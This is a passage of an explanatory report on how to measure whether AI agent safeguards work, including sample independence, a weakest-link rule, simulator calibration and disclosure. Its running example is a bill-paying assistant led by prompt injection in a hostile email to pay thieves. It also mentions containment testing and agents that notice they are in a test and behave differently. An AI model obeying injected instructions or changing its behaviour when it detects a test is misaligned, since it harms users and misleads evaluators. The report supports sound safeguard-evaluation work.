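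Trials are independent if the result of one does not help to predict the result of another. Suppose the firm writes 100 scams and has a language model reword each one 30 times. If the payment check compares account numbers and ignores the wording, it will return the same result for all 30 versions of a scam. The firm then has 3,000 payments but only 100 independent trials, so the upper limit is 3% rather than 0.1%.

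Test results for agents that operate computers suggest that repeated runs can be almost this uninformative. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) uses results from three frontier models on about 19,500 task configurations, each run three times. The agent failed every run in about 68% of configurations and succeeded in every run in about 32%. If each run had an independent 32% chance of success, the agent would have failed all three runs in only 31% of configurations and succeeded in all three in 3%. These were ordinary tasks, so results may differ for repeated attacks.

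A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of versions of each scam and ρ is the correlation between their results. With n = 3,000, m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, n_eff is about 194 and the upper limit about 1.5%. A test without any misses gives no information about ρ, so a cautious tester would count scams instead of versions.

If a safeguard misses some scams, a statistical model can separate differences between scams from chance differences between runs. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used such a model, called a mixed model, to analyze results from 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks. In many cases the mixed model measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods. It also estimates the difficulty of each question. Applied to a safeguard, it would show which scams cause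 most of the misses.

The firm can save money by concentrating trials where they are most informative. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

None of these methods reduces abstraction error. If the firm ran 3,000 fraudulent payments through the simulated check in the example, the 95% interval for the miss rate would be about 9% to 11%, but the live miss rate is 30%.

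### The weakest link

A test usually has some strong features and some weak ones. Singh and colleagues propose a rule for deciding what such mixed evidence supports. For each relevant dimension of the test, such as fidelity, containment or coverage of attacks, the evaluator grades the evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong. Let Rel(D) be the set of dimensions whose failure would, on its own, invalidate a deployment claim D, and let e(d) be the grade for dimension d. The support for the claim is then the lowest grade in the set:

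E(D) = min e(d), for d in Rel(D)

If nobody knows how good a dimension is, it counts as absent. Improving any dimension other than the weakest leaves the result unchanged.

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to the claim that an agent that does well in WebArena and ToolSandbox can safely act on a user's real accounts. WebArena has working copies of websites, while ToolSandbox simulates tools and tracks their state. The evidence is strong on observability and reproducibility, because the tests log every call and a tester can repeat them exactly. It is weak on containment and on attacks, since the tasks rarely include prompt injection. Neither testbed reproduces the consequences of acting on real accounts, so under the rule the support for the claim is "absent", however many tasks the agent completes.

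The rule helps prevent a common mistake, which is letting many well-documented runs make up for something the test never included. But the verdict depends on which dimensions the evaluator considers necessary. For cars and industrial control systems, Singh and colleagues take these from existing safety and security standards. For agents that use tools, which no such standard covers, they rely on a threat model and acknowledge that the verdict is easier to dispute. They also assigned the grades themselves.

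Singh and colleagues call the rule a conservative lower bound, but it can be too generous. Suppose a claim depends on four assumptions, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. The minimum is 90%, but the chance that all four are true is only 66%. This example does not contradict the rule, because they say that their grades are not probabilities. But it shows that several moderate weaknesses can add up to a serious one, which taking the minimum misses.

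The rule can also be too strict if an evaluator applies it mechanically. The simulated bank in the example never refuses a payment, so it provides no evidence on bank refusals. But this omission can only raise the measured attack success rate, so it doesn't weaken a claim that the rate is below some limit. An evaluator who knows that an error can only raise the measured rate should leave that dimension out of Rel(D) for such a claim.

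### Correcting a cheap test with a few realistic ones

Instead of grading a simulation as weak, a tester can measure its error on a small sample and correct for it. Robotics researchers do this because real robots are slow and expensive to test. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a method called prediction-powered inference. The tester runs a small number n of cases both in reality and in simulation, and a much larger number N in simulation only. The estimate is

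estimate = (average simulated result over the N cases) + (average of real minus simulated result over the n pairs)

The second term corrects for the simulation's systematic error. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), another robotics paper, requires the tester to choose the paired cases at random. If the firm picked the easiest fraudulent payments for its live sample, the correction would be wrong for the others.

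How much the simulation helps depends on whether the check misses the same cases there as in the realistic test. Suppose the firm runs 200 fraudulent payments in a realistic test and the check misses 60 of them (30%). It then runs the same 200 in a simulation, along with 3,000 others, and the simulated miss rate is the same for both groups. The corrected estimate is 30% in every row of this invented example, but its precision varies.

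| Simulated results on the 200 paired payments | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Simulation not used | ±6.4 points |
| 56 misses, 55 of them also missed in the realistic test | ±2.9 points |
| 20 misses, all also missed in the realistic test | ±5.6 points |
| 20 misses, unrelated to those in the realistic test | ±7.7 points |

Without the good simulation, the firm would need nearly 1,000 realistic trials to get the same precision. Using the simulation in the last row makes the estimate worse. The firm can prevent this by giving simulated results less weight when they match the real ones poorly.

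*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026), a supply-chain study, provides some evidence that an imperfect simulator can be useful in practice. It compares forecasts of what happens after a company adopts a new policy. Forecasters trained on simulations of the new policy made smaller errors than the same kind of forecaster trained on real data from the old policy, although the simulator differed measurably from reality. Recalibrating with early real results reduced the average error further, at best from 9.4% to 6.9%. The improvement was mostly limited to forecasts up to three weeks ahead and did not appear in every setting. No one was trying to exploit the forecasts, so the result may not carry over to safeguards.

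Calibration does not help much with very low rates. Suppose the check misses none of the 200 payments in either test. The measured correction is zero, but the miss rate under realistic conditions could still be 1.5%, even if the check also misses nothing in 3,000 simulated trials. To claim that this rate is below 1 in 1,000, the firm needs about 3,000 realistic trials, unless it has other reasons to trust the simulation.

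A worked example in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, has a similar limit. The tester observes 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.3%), a difference that exceeds the chosen tolerance. After improvements, the simulator produces 58 in 2,000 (2.9%). The tester then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points.

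That standard error describes the simulator. The 95% interval from the road data alone runs from about 2.1% to 5.4%, and 50,000 simulated runs narrow it only if the tester has reason to believe the simulator is more accurate than the road data can show. The tester also improved the simulator after seeing the road results, so a new set of road scenarios would be a fairer check.

Before the firm has any paired results, it can use the weakest-link rule to avoid claiming too much and to see which weakness to work on. Once it has a random sample of pairs, calibration gives a corrected estimate with an interval, which is more informative than a grade. The correction applies only to the realistic testbed the firm used, which may differ from deployment.

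### Step by step, or realistic from the start

Many developers begin with simulation, continue with emulation and test accounts, and finish with a gradual release. Simulation reveals crude faults cheaply and without risk to anyone, so developers do not waste expensive live trials on, for example, a payment check that crashes on foreign currencies. Developers also know more about how the agent behaves by the time it can reach real people.

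The main disadvantage is that the developer discovers abstraction error late. In the invented example, the firm could spend months improving a check that misses 10% of simulated frauds before learning that the check misses 30% of live ones. By then, it may also have discarded the better of two checks. In Wang and colleagues' tests of safeguards in three environments, two safeguards kept the same order in 73% of comparisons, so a choice made in one environment would often be wrong in another.

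Early realistic testing reveals large errors sooner. Suppose the firm starts by sending 100 attacks to a live test account. About 15 lead to an attempted payment, and the check misses five of those. The 95% interval for the miss rate is very wide, from 15% to 58%, but it excludes the 10% miss rate from the simulation. The firm then knows that something is wrong with its simulation while rebuilding it still takes little work.

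Small realistic tests are less useful for choosing between similar safeguards. If the firm tests two checks on 50 realistic frauds each, and their true miss rates are 15% and 30%, the better check scores better about 96% of the time. If the true rates are 25% and 30%, this falls to about 67%, below the 73% from Wang and colleagues' environments. The two percentages come from different situations, but they show that a small realistic test can be as unreliable as a large unrealistic one.

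Singh and colleagues describe stages that run from an offline benchmark through simulation to a supervised field trial and monitoring after release. They warn that the stages are "not a universal maturity ladder", because each relaxes a different assumption and a later one is not automatically better. The firm learns less about thieves from a field trial with five cooperative users than from a simulation with skilled attackers.

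The best plan for the bill-paying firm is probably to start with about 100 attacks on a test account whose limits the assistant cannot change, so the test can be realistic without being dangerous. The firm can then use the results to improve its simulation, run most of its comparisons there, and check the final version on a fresh realistic sample.

The stepwise order is safer for an agent that might attack other people's systems. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to have both people and AI systems test containment before relying on it, and to use AI systems for these tests only where actions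 outside the intended scope could not harm critical systems.

### What official guidance asks for

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's voluntary code for providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, contains the most explicit requirements on validity. Signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are accurate within the test, which a developer can support with large enough samples and repeated runs under different conditions. External validity means the results can represent the model's behaviour outside the test.

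The code suggests that developers show external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how diverse it is. This standard is modest because a developer can list every difference without measuring how much any of them changes the result. Other parts of the code are stricter and require evaluators to match the model's expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools. When the decision to accept a risk depends on a safeguard, evaluators must also test whether it works under attack and consider how likely its effectiveness is to change. A fixed set of old attacks would not meet that requirement for the payment check.

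NIST's guidance covers a narrower range of tests. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, of voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST invited comments until the end of March. It acknowledges that such benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft in July 2026. It asks evaluators to reflect the conditions of actual use "as far as is practical", to balance thoroughness against cost, and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The Network left tests of safeguards and of agents out of the document's scope, although it says many of the practices also apply to agents. The bill-paying firm would therefore find good general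 advice there, but nothing on how realistic its imitation bank has to be.

NIST is also trying a less artificial approach in its ARIA programme. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a pilot that assesses language models under varied real-world conditions and combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers.

The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA focus more on running tests safely than on getting valid results. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they call for minimal access, strict lists of permitted network connections and a risk assessment before each evaluation. The practices define a control incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so if a hostile email causes the bill-paying assistant to send money to a thief, the payment does not count. A firm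 that tracked only control incidents would miss the harm that its payment check is meant to prevent.

In the same month, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which describes the practices AISI thinks frontier developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. This suggests that even the best-resourced developers do not yet have an agreed set of practices.

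### What to disclose about a testbed

Readers of a safeguard test need enough detail to judge whether its result applies to their own agent. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the result with the environment, assumptions, measurement procedure, range of scenarios and uncertainty. For the payment check, the report might read: "In an emulation using the firm's supplier records from 1 March, the check released 45 of 300 fraudulent payments (15%, 95% interval 11% to 19%). Each of the 300 payments was based on a different scam. We counted held payments as stopped."

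The rest of the report should cover the following:

- Components: which of the model, safeguard, tools, data, users and attacker were real, and which versions the tester used. The label "sandboxed" does not answer this.
- Differences from deployment: what the testbed left out, which rates this probably affects and in which direction. If the tester ran some cases in a more realistic testbed, the report should give both results for each case.
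- Attacks: how many distinct attacks there were, who wrote them, what the attackers knew about the safeguard and whether they could revise their attacks after a failure.
- Separate rates: how many attacks reached the agent, led to an attempted action, got past the safeguard and took effect, with the counts as well as the percentages.
- Cost to ordinary users: utility with and without the safeguard, and false alarms per action and per task.
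- Scoring: what counted as success, who or what judged it, and how often human reviewers disagreed with an automated judge.
- Budget: how many steps, attempts and how much computing power the agent had. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes an agent's measured capability.
- Excluded runs: how many runs crashed, hit a safety limit or never faced the risk, and how the tester counted them.
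- Signs of a test: how often the agent said that it was in a test, and whether its behaviour differed in those runs.
- Containment: what the agent could reach, how the tester checked the limits, and any action outside the intended scope.

Some of this information could help an attacker. A firm that publishes every scam its check missed gives thieves a list of methods to try. Details of a test network may also help a later agent recognise it. The tester can publish only the number and type of attacks, and give the full texts, logs and network settings to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement.
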